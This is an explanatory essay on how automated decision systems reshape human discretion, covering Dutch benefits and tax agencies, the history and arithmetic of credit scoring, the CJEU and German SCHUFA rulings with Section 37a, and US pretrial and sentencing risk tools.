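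More than twenty years later, Lokin finds that the Dutch parliament's tools for scrutiny have not kept pace. In 2024 it emerged that the UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, had for years made mistakes about who was entitled to disability benefits and how much they should get. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2025 that the UWV's software applied some legal rules incorrectly and that it had not updated one system after the law changed. Lokin notes that the agency's quality controls included no visible process for caseworkers, lawyers and programmers to translate the law together and validate their choices. The Dutch tax administration has developed a method for this, in which staff document every interpretation of a rule and test it on concrete cases. But they start only after the lower house has passed the bill, when it is too late to fix a rule that will not work.

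### The 2020 revision

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) updated the thesis with two further Dutch cases, which van Eck had studied in 2015 and 2016. For child benefit, the municipality registers a birth and passes the data to the Social Insurance Bank, whose system prepares an application for the parents to check. In 2014 the computer decided 77 percent of applications. Officials handled the rest because the system had flagged possible fraud or because the case had a foreign element and incomplete data. The tax administration's computers decided about 90 percent of 11 million yearly returns, leaving about 1.1 million for officials.

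These systems also passed data to one another. The tax decision fixed a person's official income, which went into a national database that other agencies used for means-tested benefits. A mistake in one office could therefore cause wrong decisions in several others, and it was hard to undo. When an agency withdrew a decision already stored as a code, it sometimes could not delete the code and could only add a note that the code was wrong. Even the agencies' own IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the software, which had grown over many years. This undermines the earlier proposal to publish decision trees, since the agencies could not extract the rules they would need to publish.

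The revision adds two groups to the people who hold discretion. The first is small teams of software developers, who now propose frequent changes instead of one large redesign. At the fines agency, they worked in a building separate from the main operation and had no formal authority, but they steered much of the development. The second is data analysts, who look for patterns in past cases without changing the decision rules. They help determine which tax returns to check, which debts to pursue, and which taxpayers can use a "green lane" because they seem unlikely to cheat. The tax administration had announced that data analysis would replace its hand-written rules for spotting fraud risks.

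Data analysis changes the thesis more than Zouridis and colleagues' emphasis on continuity suggests. A programmer who defines "living away from home" is interpreting a statute, and a court can rule on whether the interpretation is right. When an analyst finds that certain returns are often wrong, the analyst is choosing where to send inspectors, and there is usually no statutory standard for judging that choice. Zouridis and colleagues note that ministers and senior managers must still approve each new application, so formal authority has not moved. They call for research on how much control those managers have in practice.

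They left artificial intelligence largely to later work, and Dutch scholars now disagree about using it to make decisions. Lokin argues that no self-learning model, including generative AI, should decide anyone's legal entitlement, because such a decision must rest on facts and rules traceable to the law, not on probabilities calculated from other people's data. Lokin reads a 2025 article by Zouridis as not ruling this out. Dutch government guidance doesn't rule it out either, but asks for a risk analysis and some human intervention. A junior minister told parliament that they knew of no Dutch public body using generative AI to take decisions.

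### Do officials lose discretion?

Other researchers doubted that computers had to reduce officials' freedom. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (2015), Buffat reviewed the small literature then available and contrasted two positions. Under the "curtailment thesis", technology reduces or eliminates the discretion of frontline staff, while under the "enablement thesis", it gives staff and citizens additional resources, such as information they can use to argue for a different outcome.

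Some fieldwork found that officials' discretion had changed form. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which concluded that officials in automated offices were still free to interpret, but that managers could no longer see them doing it. An official who cannot change the formula can still choose how to describe the facts that go into it. Kalman's *Don't Blame Me, It's Just the Computer Telling Me To Do This* (2015) describes a similar effect among Canadian border officers. Computers made it harder for them to let a traveller off by not applying the law, but gave them new discretion because they could attribute a demand to the computer.

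De Boer and Raaphorst (2021), in *Automation and discretion*, tested the curtailment thesis (that automation reduces officials' discretion) with a survey of 549 Dutch food and product safety inspectors. Of these, 82 used a new system called INSPECT, which turned an inspector's observations into a verdict on whether a business complied. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict. Users felt slightly less free (a correlation of −0.11), but the effect was not significant at the 5 percent level in the full statistical model. Users also reported applying the rules more strictly and paying more attention to colleagues' views, though the evidence for the second difference was weaker. Their sense of lost freedom did not explain either difference.

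De Boer and Raaphorst describe this result once as a lack of evidence that discretion was curtailed and once as evidence that it was. Both descriptions are too strong. They measured discretion with one question, about whether the inspectorate's policy felt like a harness, and compared users with non-users at a single point in time. The survey also did not measure how often inspectors changed a verdict.

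The kind of system also matters. For *Street-level bureaucrats as policymakers in the implementation of information system* (2024), Rossi, Tuurnas and Stenvall interviewed ten social service workers in the Finnish city of Vantaa about a new client records system. The workers could use their own judgement in how they adopted it, though their organisation and wider institutions limited what they could achieve. That is believable, but a records system does not propose outcomes, so the study offers little evidence about offices where software does.

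Busch and Henriksen's literature review *Digital discretion* (2018) suggests that both sides may be right about different values. It concludes that digital tools can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public service while weakening professional and relational ones. For example, an applicant may get fairer treatment compared with other applicants but find nobody who understands their situation.

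### Twenty-one studies compared

Putri and Syahrina (2026), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, compared how automated decision-making affected officials' discretion across types of public work. They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for studies of automated or algorithmic decisions in the public sector and got 272 results. Limiting these to open-access social science in English left 93, of which four dated from before 2020. After reading abstracts and then 63 full texts, they kept 24 empirical case studies and dropped three that covered several sectors at once. They coded discretion as "curtailed" if a study described officials as less able to override the system, "enabled" if it emphasised support for their decisions, and "continuation" if officials carried on much as before.

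| Sector | Studies | Usual role of the software | Effect on discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social welfare and public health | 13 | Suggests a decision | Curtailed |
| Employment services | 4 | Decides unless an official intervenes | Curtailed |
| Permits, licences and similar administration | 2 | Suggests a decision | Enabled, partly curtailed |
| Courts | 1 | Suggests a decision | Enabled, partly curtailed |
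| Policing | 1 | Supplies information | Continues |

The shift was strongest in employment services. In Poland, officials overrode the computed category in fewer than 4 percent of cases, and in Sweden, the employment service severely restricted departures from the algorithm's recommendation. Portuguese counsellors, by contrast, kept most of their discretion, but they had good reason to ignore their system, which was immature and used data from 2009 and 2010.

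Putri and Syahrina attribute the differences to how standardised the decisions were before automation. Employment offices already sorted people into categories, whereas welfare officials had to consider needs that are hard to measure. This agrees with Bovens and Zouridis on if-then laws. Permits fit less well, since they are highly rule-bound yet show less curtailment. Putri and Syahrina attribute that to legal demands for accountability, but with only two studies it is hard to tell whether the explanation holds or only fits these cases.

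The rows for courts and policing each rest on a single case, and the policing case concerned officials who advise on national security, not officers on patrol. In the court study, paralegals who prepared files predicted the judge's decision correctly 67 percent of the time on their own and 48 percent with the system. A system can therefore count as enabling while making its users less accurate. The table also omits variation within sectors. It classes welfare software as "suggests", but practitioners using one Swedish system said it made about a third of the decisions itself.

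Ten of the 21 studies came from Sweden and the Netherlands, and the search excluded paywalled work. A larger review, Johansson's *Research on digital discretion* (2025), covered 168 articles on how digital technology affects officials' autonomy. The smaller review provides good evidence that the effect varies, but its evidence on the size of the effect outside welfare is weak.

### Why offices adopted the systems

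The most basic reason for the shift was caseload. Lokin argues that Dutch agencies no longer have any choice but to automate, because the welfare state has produced so many rules and covers so many people that nobody could apply them by hand. This argument is persuasive for 11 million tax returns, but it does not explain why an office would also automate unusual cases, which staff could examine in the time saved on simple ones.

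Cost helps explain that. Dutch governments cut the budgets of these agencies from the early 1990s and expected digital systems to make up the difference. Denmark moved part of the work to the public. According to *The reorganization of the bureaucratic encounter in a digitized public administration*, it required people to apply online for services such as rent subsidies and day care from 2012, as part of a strategy to save money through self-service. *Five bureaucratic roles in the age of digital transformation*, a study of three large Scandinavian agencies, counts the "self-servicing citizen" among the roles that have replaced the traditional official. An office can record a saving when applicants do its data entry, even if the total work is the same.

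The savings were also less certain than the budget cuts. Several large Dutch IT projects failed at great expense, which led to a parliamentary inquiry. INSPECT was supposed to make inspections more efficient and more uniform by 2020, but the responsible minister stopped its development in April 2019 because it cost too much and was badly managed.

The old grants department's treatment of women gave people good reason to distrust officials' personal judgement and want uniform decisions. De Boer and Raaphorst note that governments often justify automating complex decisions by saying it will remove or monitor human bias. A written rule that ignores sex prevents an official from paying women less, but a model trained on past decisions may not. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities used a risk model that singled out people for checks.

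Suppliers and contractors also contributed to the change. In *Digital discretion*, a study of Swedish social services, Ranerup and Henriksen name technology suppliers alongside legislators and public agencies as the forces behind automation. Bovens and Zouridis observed that standardised work is also easier to contract out. The Australian government combined outsourced employment services with automated classification of jobseekers. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Greg Marston, who found that this combination made income support less individualised but also helped reduce long-term unemployment. An agency that buys its systems from outside may later find them hard to replace. Lokin warns that the Dutch government's purchasing decisions have made it dependent on large technology companies and, through them, on US policy.

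## How did the credit score come to count as the decision?

Lending changed in much the same way as the Dutch grants office, though mostly inside private firms. Bank employees who had judged applicants in person began to work from a score, and for many applicants the score came to determine the outcome. The state influenced this shift through lending law and mortgage programmes that prescribe minimum scores. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* that computing a score can itself be a decision, even when a different company refuses the loan.

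### From the loan officer to automated underwriting

A traditional loan officer interviewed the applicant, asked around about their reputation and formed a view of their character, income and property. An officer who knew the family could trust someone whose papers looked weak, but officers could also turn people away for their sex or race without giving a reason. If two officers disagreed about an applicant, the bank could not tell whose judgment was better unless it had recorded their opinions and compared them with later repayments.

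Credit agencies, which collect and sell information about borrowers, date from the 1800s, according to Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). For a long time they supplied reports for a person to weigh. The economist David Durand tried a different approach in a 1941 study for the US National Bureau of Economic Research. He compared repaid instalment loans with loans that had gone bad, and looked for facts about the borrowers that distinguished the two groups.

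In 1956 Bill Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company that turned this method into a product. Their scorecard assigned points to each answer about facts such as years in the current job, and a clerk added them up. At first, each lender needed its own card, built from the records of its past customers. In 1989 the company, now called FICO, introduced a general score computed from the credit agencies' files, so a lender could buy a score for someone it had never dealt with.

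Automated underwriting followed in the 1990s. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, introduced systems in 1995 that read an application and the credit file and returned a recommendation within minutes. The loan officer's main task became collecting the documents the software required.

### How a score represents risk

Lenders usually express risk as odds, the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. A common formula converts odds into points:

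score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

factor = points to double the odds ÷ ln 2

The natural logarithm, ln, makes each doubling of the odds worth the same number of points. Suppose a lender wants 600 points to mean odds of 30 to 1, and 20 more points to mean twice those odds. The factor is 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.85. The offset is 600 − 28.85 × ln 30, or about 501.9.

The lender also needs a threshold. If one default costs as much as 20 good loans earn, the lender breaks even when the odds of repayment are 20 to 1, which corresponds to a score of 501.9 + 28.85 × ln 20, or about 588 points. The table expresses profit as a multiple of what one good loan earns.

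| Score | Odds of repayment | Chance of default | Profit on 1,000 loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 7.5 to 1 | 11.8% | −1,471 |
| 580 | 15 to 1 | 6.3% | −313 |
| 588 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | about 0 |
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | +323 |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% | +826 |

The credit score is a rescaled version of z, the total in a logistic regression that predicts repayment. If a missed payment in the past year has a weight of −0.69, it halves the predicted odds of repayment and lowers the score by about 20 points. A drop from 600 to 580 is enough to turn an approval into a refusal.

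Fifteen of every 16 applicants whom the lender refuses at 580 would have repaid. The lender never finds out which ones because refused applicants leave no repayment record, which is known as the selective labels problem.

The threshold also depends as much on the lender as on the applicant. A bank that loses the profit from only ten good loans on each default breaks even at a score of 568, so it would accept the applicant with a score of 580 whom the first bank turned away. The applicant's score is the same at both banks, which later became a problem for the CJEU's reasoning.

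### Lending law and public mortgage programmes

American law gave lenders a reason to prefer scorecards to judgement. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and Congress added race, age and other grounds in 1976. Under the act's regulation, staff who judge applicants themselves may consider age only where it bears on a specific element of creditworthiness, such as how long an income will last. A lender with a statistically sound scoring system may award points for age directly, as long as it does not mark down people of 62 or over.

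Public mortgage insurance changes the credit score at which a lender breaks even. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency, repays lenders when borrowers default on the loans it insures. If insurance cut the cost of a default in the example from the profit on 20 good loans to the profit on two, the lender would break even at about 522 points, where a third of borrowers default. The public insurer would bear most of those losses, so it has to set its own threshold.

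In October 2010 a Federal Housing Administration rule made minimum down payments and eligibility for insured loans depend on credit agency scores, which a private company computed. These scores are on a different scale from the example above. Borrowers with at least 580 could put down 3.5 percent of the price, those between 500 and 579 had to put down 10 percent, and those below 500 could not get an insured loan. On a $200,000 house, a buyer at 580 needed $7,000 in cash and a buyer at 579 needed $20,000.

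The FHA also has its own scorecard, which sorts applications into "accept" and "refer". A human underwriter must examine the referred ones, and the FHA forbids lenders to refuse anyone solely because of the scorecard's result. The software can therefore clear an application but not reject one. Fannie Mae took a different approach in November 2025, when it dropped its minimum score of 620 for loans that its own underwriting software assesses. The software still weighs the applicant's credit history, so the change removed a published threshold without giving the loan officer more say.

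The new section 18a of the German Banking Act (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) allows a bank to grant a consumer loan only if a credit check shows that the borrower will probably meet the obligations. The section does not mention a credit score. The check must draw on income, spending and other financial circumstances, and the bank may not use information from social networks. Because these are conditions for granting a loan, the section does not prevent a bank from refusing one on a low score alone.

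Lending can also work without private scoring agencies. Genicot notes that Belgium and France have none, and Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, adds that French law bars private agencies from collecting data on consumers. Banks there can still score applicants from their own data, but then the bank that refuses a loan knows how it computed the score.

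### The SCHUFA case

In Germany a different company usually holds that knowledge. SCHUFA, a private agency founded in Berlin in 1927, uses the data it holds on a person to predict that they will behave as groups of people with similar data did in the past. Its customers include banks, shops and telephone companies. A score often helps determine whether someone gets a loan, a mobile phone contract or a flat (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*).

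A woman called OQ in the court papers applied for a loan, and the lender refused after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held on her and demanded that it delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 percent and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether SCHUFA's computation of the score was already a decision.

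The question turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It protects people from decisions that software makes alone, if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU reads this as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
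- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the first and third exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only under narrower conditions. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

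The CJEU checked the conditions of Article 22 in turn. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. On the effect on the applicant, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It concluded that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

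The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She could ask the bank, but the bank generally does not know how the agency computed the score. The court called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by treating the score as a decision made by SCHUFA, which had the information.

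The CJEU asked whether a machine had produced the score and how heavily the bank relied on it. Under this reasoning, having a bank employee sign every refusal does not take the score outside Article 22 if the employee nearly always follows the score. Genicot expects the ruling to matter wherever one public or private organisation computes a score that another uses. A benefits office that buys a fraud score from a contractor, or gets one from the tax authority, would be in a similar position to OQ's bank.

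### How strongly is "strongly"?

Genicot welcomes the ruling but points out that the same score can be a decision at one bank and only information at another, depending on how each uses it. The GDPR requires organisations to inform people about automated decisions before processing their data. A credit agency would therefore have to know in advance how each customer will use the score, whether that customer is a bank, landlord, employer or insurer.

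The CJEU did not say how much reliance is enough. It refers both to a score on which the bank "draws strongly" and to one that plays "a determining role", which are different standards. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores and another refuses 70. The first bank clearly meets the test. The score also matters a great deal at the second, but 30 of every 100 low-scoring applicants still get a loan, so it is less clear whether that bank meets it.

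A high rate of refusals doesn't prove that the score caused them. People with low scores may also have low incomes or other debts, and banks might have turned many of them down without seeing a score. The CJEU had no evidence of what banks would have done with a different score, and took the Wiesbaden court's finding as given.

The finding also concerns only low scores. Nobody found that a high score almost always leads to a loan, and a bank that checks income will turn down some applicants with excellent scores. The score produces the decision for people below the threshold and supports a bank employee's decision for people above it.

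Genicot suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision, which would remove the need to predict how each score will be used. The American Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires agencies to disclose scores for a reasonable fee, however they are later used, and to name the key factors that lowered them. But that Act only requires disclosure, whereas Article 22 prohibits automated decisions unless an exception applies, so extending Article 22 to every score would restrict even those that lenders barely consider. A separate duty to explain all scores would solve Genicot's problem with fewer restrictions, and German law has since adopted one.

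### What the agency must explain

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the agency used and how. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, but showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. In the earlier example, the lender could explain that the applicant would have had 600 points without the missed payment, and that the threshold was 588. An agency that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

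Applicants in Germany still had to prove that Article 22 applied to them. The Nuremberg appeal court (OLG Nürnberg, 2025) placed the burden of proof on the applicant and did not require the agency to supply the missing facts, because the agency knew no more than the applicant about how its customers made their decisions. The Munich appeal court (OLG München, 2025) rejected a claim to stop automated scoring because the applicant had not shown a decision that rested mainly on the score. The Nuremberg court was right about what the agency knew, but its rule left applicants needing evidence that only the bank had, and the bank was not part of the lawsuit.

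Other judges required fuller explanations. The regional court LG Bayreuth (2025) held that an agency must explain how each piece of input data affects the score and with what weight, and that trade secrecy does not exempt it. But Janal found in September 2026 that most German civil courts had kept their old position and defended it with new arguments.

According to a conference talk by Blasek (2025), people who asked SCHUFA for information learned their scores and the general type of calculation, such as logistic regression, but not which individual facts were used or how they were weighted. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer 2026) describes a letter that one man received in October 2023. It gave him a "base score" of 20.22 percent and listed every score the agency had sent to its customers in the previous twelve months. The stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from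 2.13 to 22.43 percent for enquiries by the same bank, and the letter did not explain the difference. The odds at the higher figure are about 13 times those at the lower, a gap of some 75 points on the scale used above. A lender applying the 588-point threshold would have refused him at either score, but he could not learn from the letter what to put right.

### The four rulings of October 2026

That man was one of four people whose cases reached the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weighted the data. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA. It sent all four cases back to the appeal court, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported.

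SCHUFA had won its appeals, but the court also made future claims much easier to prove. According to the court's press release, as summarised in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026), a consumer need only show that a company received the score and made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive. If the Dresden court finds that the four claimants meet this condition, the information SCHUFA gave them in 2023 was insufficient, and that court must work out what else SCHUFA owes them.

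*SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court's written reasons name six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It cannot refuse by citing trade secrets in general terms.

The reasons also cast doubt on whether people can demand an explanation of their base score. The CJEU's test requires that a bank draw strongly on the score, but SCHUFA computes the base score only for consumers themselves, and no bank uses it. The result is odd, because the base score is one that consumers actually see.

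The presumption is practical, though it will often be wrong about individual cases. A bank that requests a score for every application will have received one shortly before every refusal, including refusals of people with high scores and low incomes. SCHUFA would then need the bank's help to show that something else explained the refusal. The court in effect made the agency, rather than the applicant, bear the consequences of missing evidence. Unlike an applicant, the agency can ask the bank for better records as part of their continuing business relationship.

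Beata Hubrig (*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, 2026) compares the presumption to lightning and thunder. If SCHUFA transmits a score and a refusal soon follows, the law assumes the two are connected. Hubrig approves of this but calls the rest of the rulings a fatal step, because people can find out how the score is calculated only after it has harmed them. In Hubrig's view, this reduces a right to control one's own data to a means of limiting damage.

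Her objection is fair as policy, since someone about to apply for a mortgage has good reason to check the calculation first, but the court's reading of the GDPR is harder to fault. The fuller right to an explanation applies only when there is an automated decision, and under the CJEU's test a score counts as one only when it affects somebody, so Germany needed a statute to give everyone an explanation in advance.

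### Section 37a

The CJEU had classified the credit score as a decision and so as prohibited in principle. The German legislature responded by authorising it. In April 2026, the Bundestag adopted Section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act as part of a consumer credit law, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). Section 37a came into force on 20 November. It uses the second exception in Article 22 of the GDPR to permit automated decisions based on scores, under conditions set out in detail in the law, so scores can still determine who gets a loan.

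The old provision, section 31, regulated only the use of scores. The Wiesbaden court had doubted that this could authorise an agency to create them, and section 37a covers both. It bans the scoring of minors and excludes several kinds of data:

- sensitive data as defined in the GDPR, such as health or ethnic origin
- age, sex and name
- personal data from the use of social networks
- payments into and out of bank accounts
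- addresses

These bans affect data that SCHUFA had used. Rijo lists date of birth, sex and the number of known addresses among the "general data" in the scores from 2023. In some circumstances the agency also used address data, which Section 31 had allowed if it was not the only data and the person knew it was being used.

The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that excluding statistically relevant data can worsen predictions if no other data make up for the loss. To take an invented example, applicants aged 20 and 50 have files that are identical except for age, but the younger group repays at odds of 15 to 1 and the older group at 60 to 1. With age in the model, they score 580 and 620, and a lender with a cutoff of 588 accepts only the older group. Without age, both groups get the same score. If the groups are equally large, that score is about 594, and the lender accepts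 everyone, including the 20-year-olds on whom it expects to lose money. If more than about two-thirds of the applicants are 20, the shared score falls below the cutoff, and the lender refuses the 50-year-olds as well.

Bitkom is therefore right that such bans have drawbacks, some of which can affect consumers. But 15 of every 16 applicants in the younger group would have repaid, and a lender that used age would have refused all of them for something they could not change. The Bundestag put these applicants' interests above accuracy, while the American regulation lets a statistical model use age, and more data cannot settle which approach is right.

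Section 37a also introduces a duty to explain scores that applies even without a refusal. Anyone can ask an organisation that creates such scores for the personal data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential criteria, how informative the particular score is, and who received it. The organisation must answer in clear and simple language. This meets much of Hubrig's objection for scores under the new law, although an agency need not disclose the other weights and has to keep the information for only one year.

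SCHUFA had begun to introduce a simpler score with twelve criteria in spring 2026. In a parliamentary question printed with the federal government's reply, Bundesregierung (2026), members of the Bundestag argued that the new model still leaves people dependent on assessments that are hard to follow. The published criteria make a score easier to calculate, but an applicant cannot learn from them where a bank has set its threshold, and section 37a does not oblige the agency to find out.

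People can also contest a decision based on a score, give their own view and have a human decide. For the review to be genuine, that person needs evidence to judge by. An employee at the credit agency can correct a wrong entry but has no obvious basis for choosing a different probability. A bank employee can override a low score, but the Banking Act still forbids the loan unless the credit check shows that repayment is likely. The employee would need other evidence of that, such as payslips or a record of savings.

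## Do risk scores decide for judges and child-protection workers?

In 1928, thirteen years before Durand's study of consumer borrowers, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a points table for predicting which Illinois prisoners would violate parole. Courts, prisons, police forces and child-protection agencies now use many such tools, but officials differ in how closely they follow them. American judges have often departed from the score, while prison staff in Catalonia and police officers across Spain have seldom done so.

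### From parole boards to actuarial tools

Parole boards traditionally relied on clinical judgement, the impression members formed from reading the file and perhaps speaking to the prisoner. Burgess compared the records of 3,000 paroled men on 21 facts, such as offence and work history. A man earned a point for each fact on which men like him had broken parole less often than average. Of the men with 16 or more points, 1.5 percent had broken parole, compared with 76 percent of those with two to four points. In the 1930s Illinois hired staff to compute such predictions for its parole board.

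This is actuarial prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the same facts in the same way for everyone, as when an insurer sets a premium. Burgess's version still relied a good deal on impressions. One of the 21 facts was the prisoner's "social type", with categories such as "hobo" and "ne'er-do-well". Burgess also tested the points on the men whose records he had used to assign them, which makes any formula look more accurate than it will be for new people.

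The psychologist Paul Meehl argued for using formulas in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about twenty comparisons of formulas with professional judgement, and the formula did at least as well in nearly all of them. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix*, an article in the journal *Federal Probation*, reports that later research also favours actuarial tools, and describes them as more objective and better at predicting behaviour than professional judgement alone.

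In the 1970s, the US federal parole board used a table to link its predictions to the time prisoners served. The table gave a customary range of months for each combination of a prisoner's score and the severity of the offence, and examiners had to explain any departure from that range. Many American courts now use a score and a table in the same way when they decide whether to release someone before trial.

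### From a criminal record to a recommended action

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that predicts whether an arrested person, if released, will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent offence. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. The tool uses nine facts about the person's age, current charges and criminal history, and leaves out race and sex. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that promotes the tool, sets out the points for each prediction. The table shows the points for missing a court date and for being arrested again.

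| Fact | Points towards a new arrest | Points towards missing court |
|---|---|---|
| Another charge already pending | 3 | 1 |
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | none |
| Earlier sentence to jail or prison | 2 | none |
| Missed a court date in the past two years | 1, or 2 if more than once | 2, or 4 if more than once |
| Missed a court date before that | none | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 1 for a misdemeanour, 1 for a felony | 1 for either or both |
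| Earlier violent conviction | 1, or 2 for three or more | none |

Suppose a hypothetical 22-year-old is arrested for theft with a charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and a court date missed last year. The points for a new arrest are 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7, and those for missing court are 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The tool converts each total to a score from 1 to 6, which gives 5 for a new arrest and 4 for missing court. If the person had already turned 23 when arrested, the new-arrest score would have been 4.

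Each jurisdiction decides what a score of 5 means for release by drawing up a matrix, a grid that assigns a level of release to each pair of scores. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the 22-year-old at the fourth of five levels, which means release under intensive supervision, with two meetings and two telephone calls a month. In rural California, the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix* puts the same person at the second of three levels, with telephone check-ins and any conditions the case calls for. If the defendant were 23, the level would drop to the lowest in Calaveras but stay at the fourth in New Orleans.

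The gap is widest for people who score 6 on both scales. New Orleans recommends a hearing on whether to detain them, while Calaveras recommends release with a monthly office visit. The prediction is the same in both places, so the difference comes entirely from local policy.

Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and others to choose the level of release conditions for each box of the matrix together, with a typical person in mind. At first, they do not know how often people with each score fail to appear in their own jurisdiction. The guide also advises limiting the kinds of case in which judges depart from the matrix, so that departures remain exceptions. A judge who follows the recommendation therefore defers to the group's view of how much risk is acceptable as well as to a statistical formula.

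The tool's promoters cannot control those choices. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* advises that no matrix should recommend detention or money bail, because detention requires a proper legal process and money bail does not improve court appearance or public safety. Many places have recommended money bail anyway, including Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran the best-known experiment on the tool.

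### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment in every case and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Judges could reject the default by giving a brief reason. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million Kentucky cases and found that bail practices changed markedly at first, but that judges then drifted back towards their old habits.

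Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac report in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations. It rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent. The median judge rejected the default about two-thirds of the time. On paper, the score determined the decision unless a judge intervened, but judges could intervene so easily that they did so in most cases.

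Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, a score below a cut-off produced a recommendation to divert the offender from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it. These groups are nearly alike apart from the recommendation, so the comparison comes close to isolating its effect on sentencing.

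Offenders who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. The recommendation therefore changed whether someone went to jail or prison in roughly six of every 100 cases near the cut-off. It had this effect even though judges overall diverted fewer than half of the offenders for whom the tool recommended it.

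Stevenson and Doleac estimated the net effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for the assessment with those who were not, before and after its introduction. Imprisonment for nonviolent offences did not fall overall, because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. The study found no robust evidence that reoffending declined, as it should have if the scores had helped judges identify riskier offenders. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

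Part of the reason was age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises the score, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. The assessment raised young offenders' chance of being locked up by 4 percentage points relative to older offenders, but would have raised it by 15 points if judges had fully followed it. Judges who kept a high-scoring 19-year-old out of prison may have known the risk and thought that prison was undeserved.

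Black defendants had higher scores on average, but Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in the disparity in sentence lengths. Disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the low-risk label. One cause was that judges treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than black defendants with the same scores, so overrides can introduce unfairness as well as correct it.

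Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences for people with high scores, yet imprisonment of sex offenders fell after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score made leniency politically safer for judges, because they could point to it if the person offended again. This is conjecture, but several judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends harms a judge more than imprisoning someone who would not have reoffended. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and likewise found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures.

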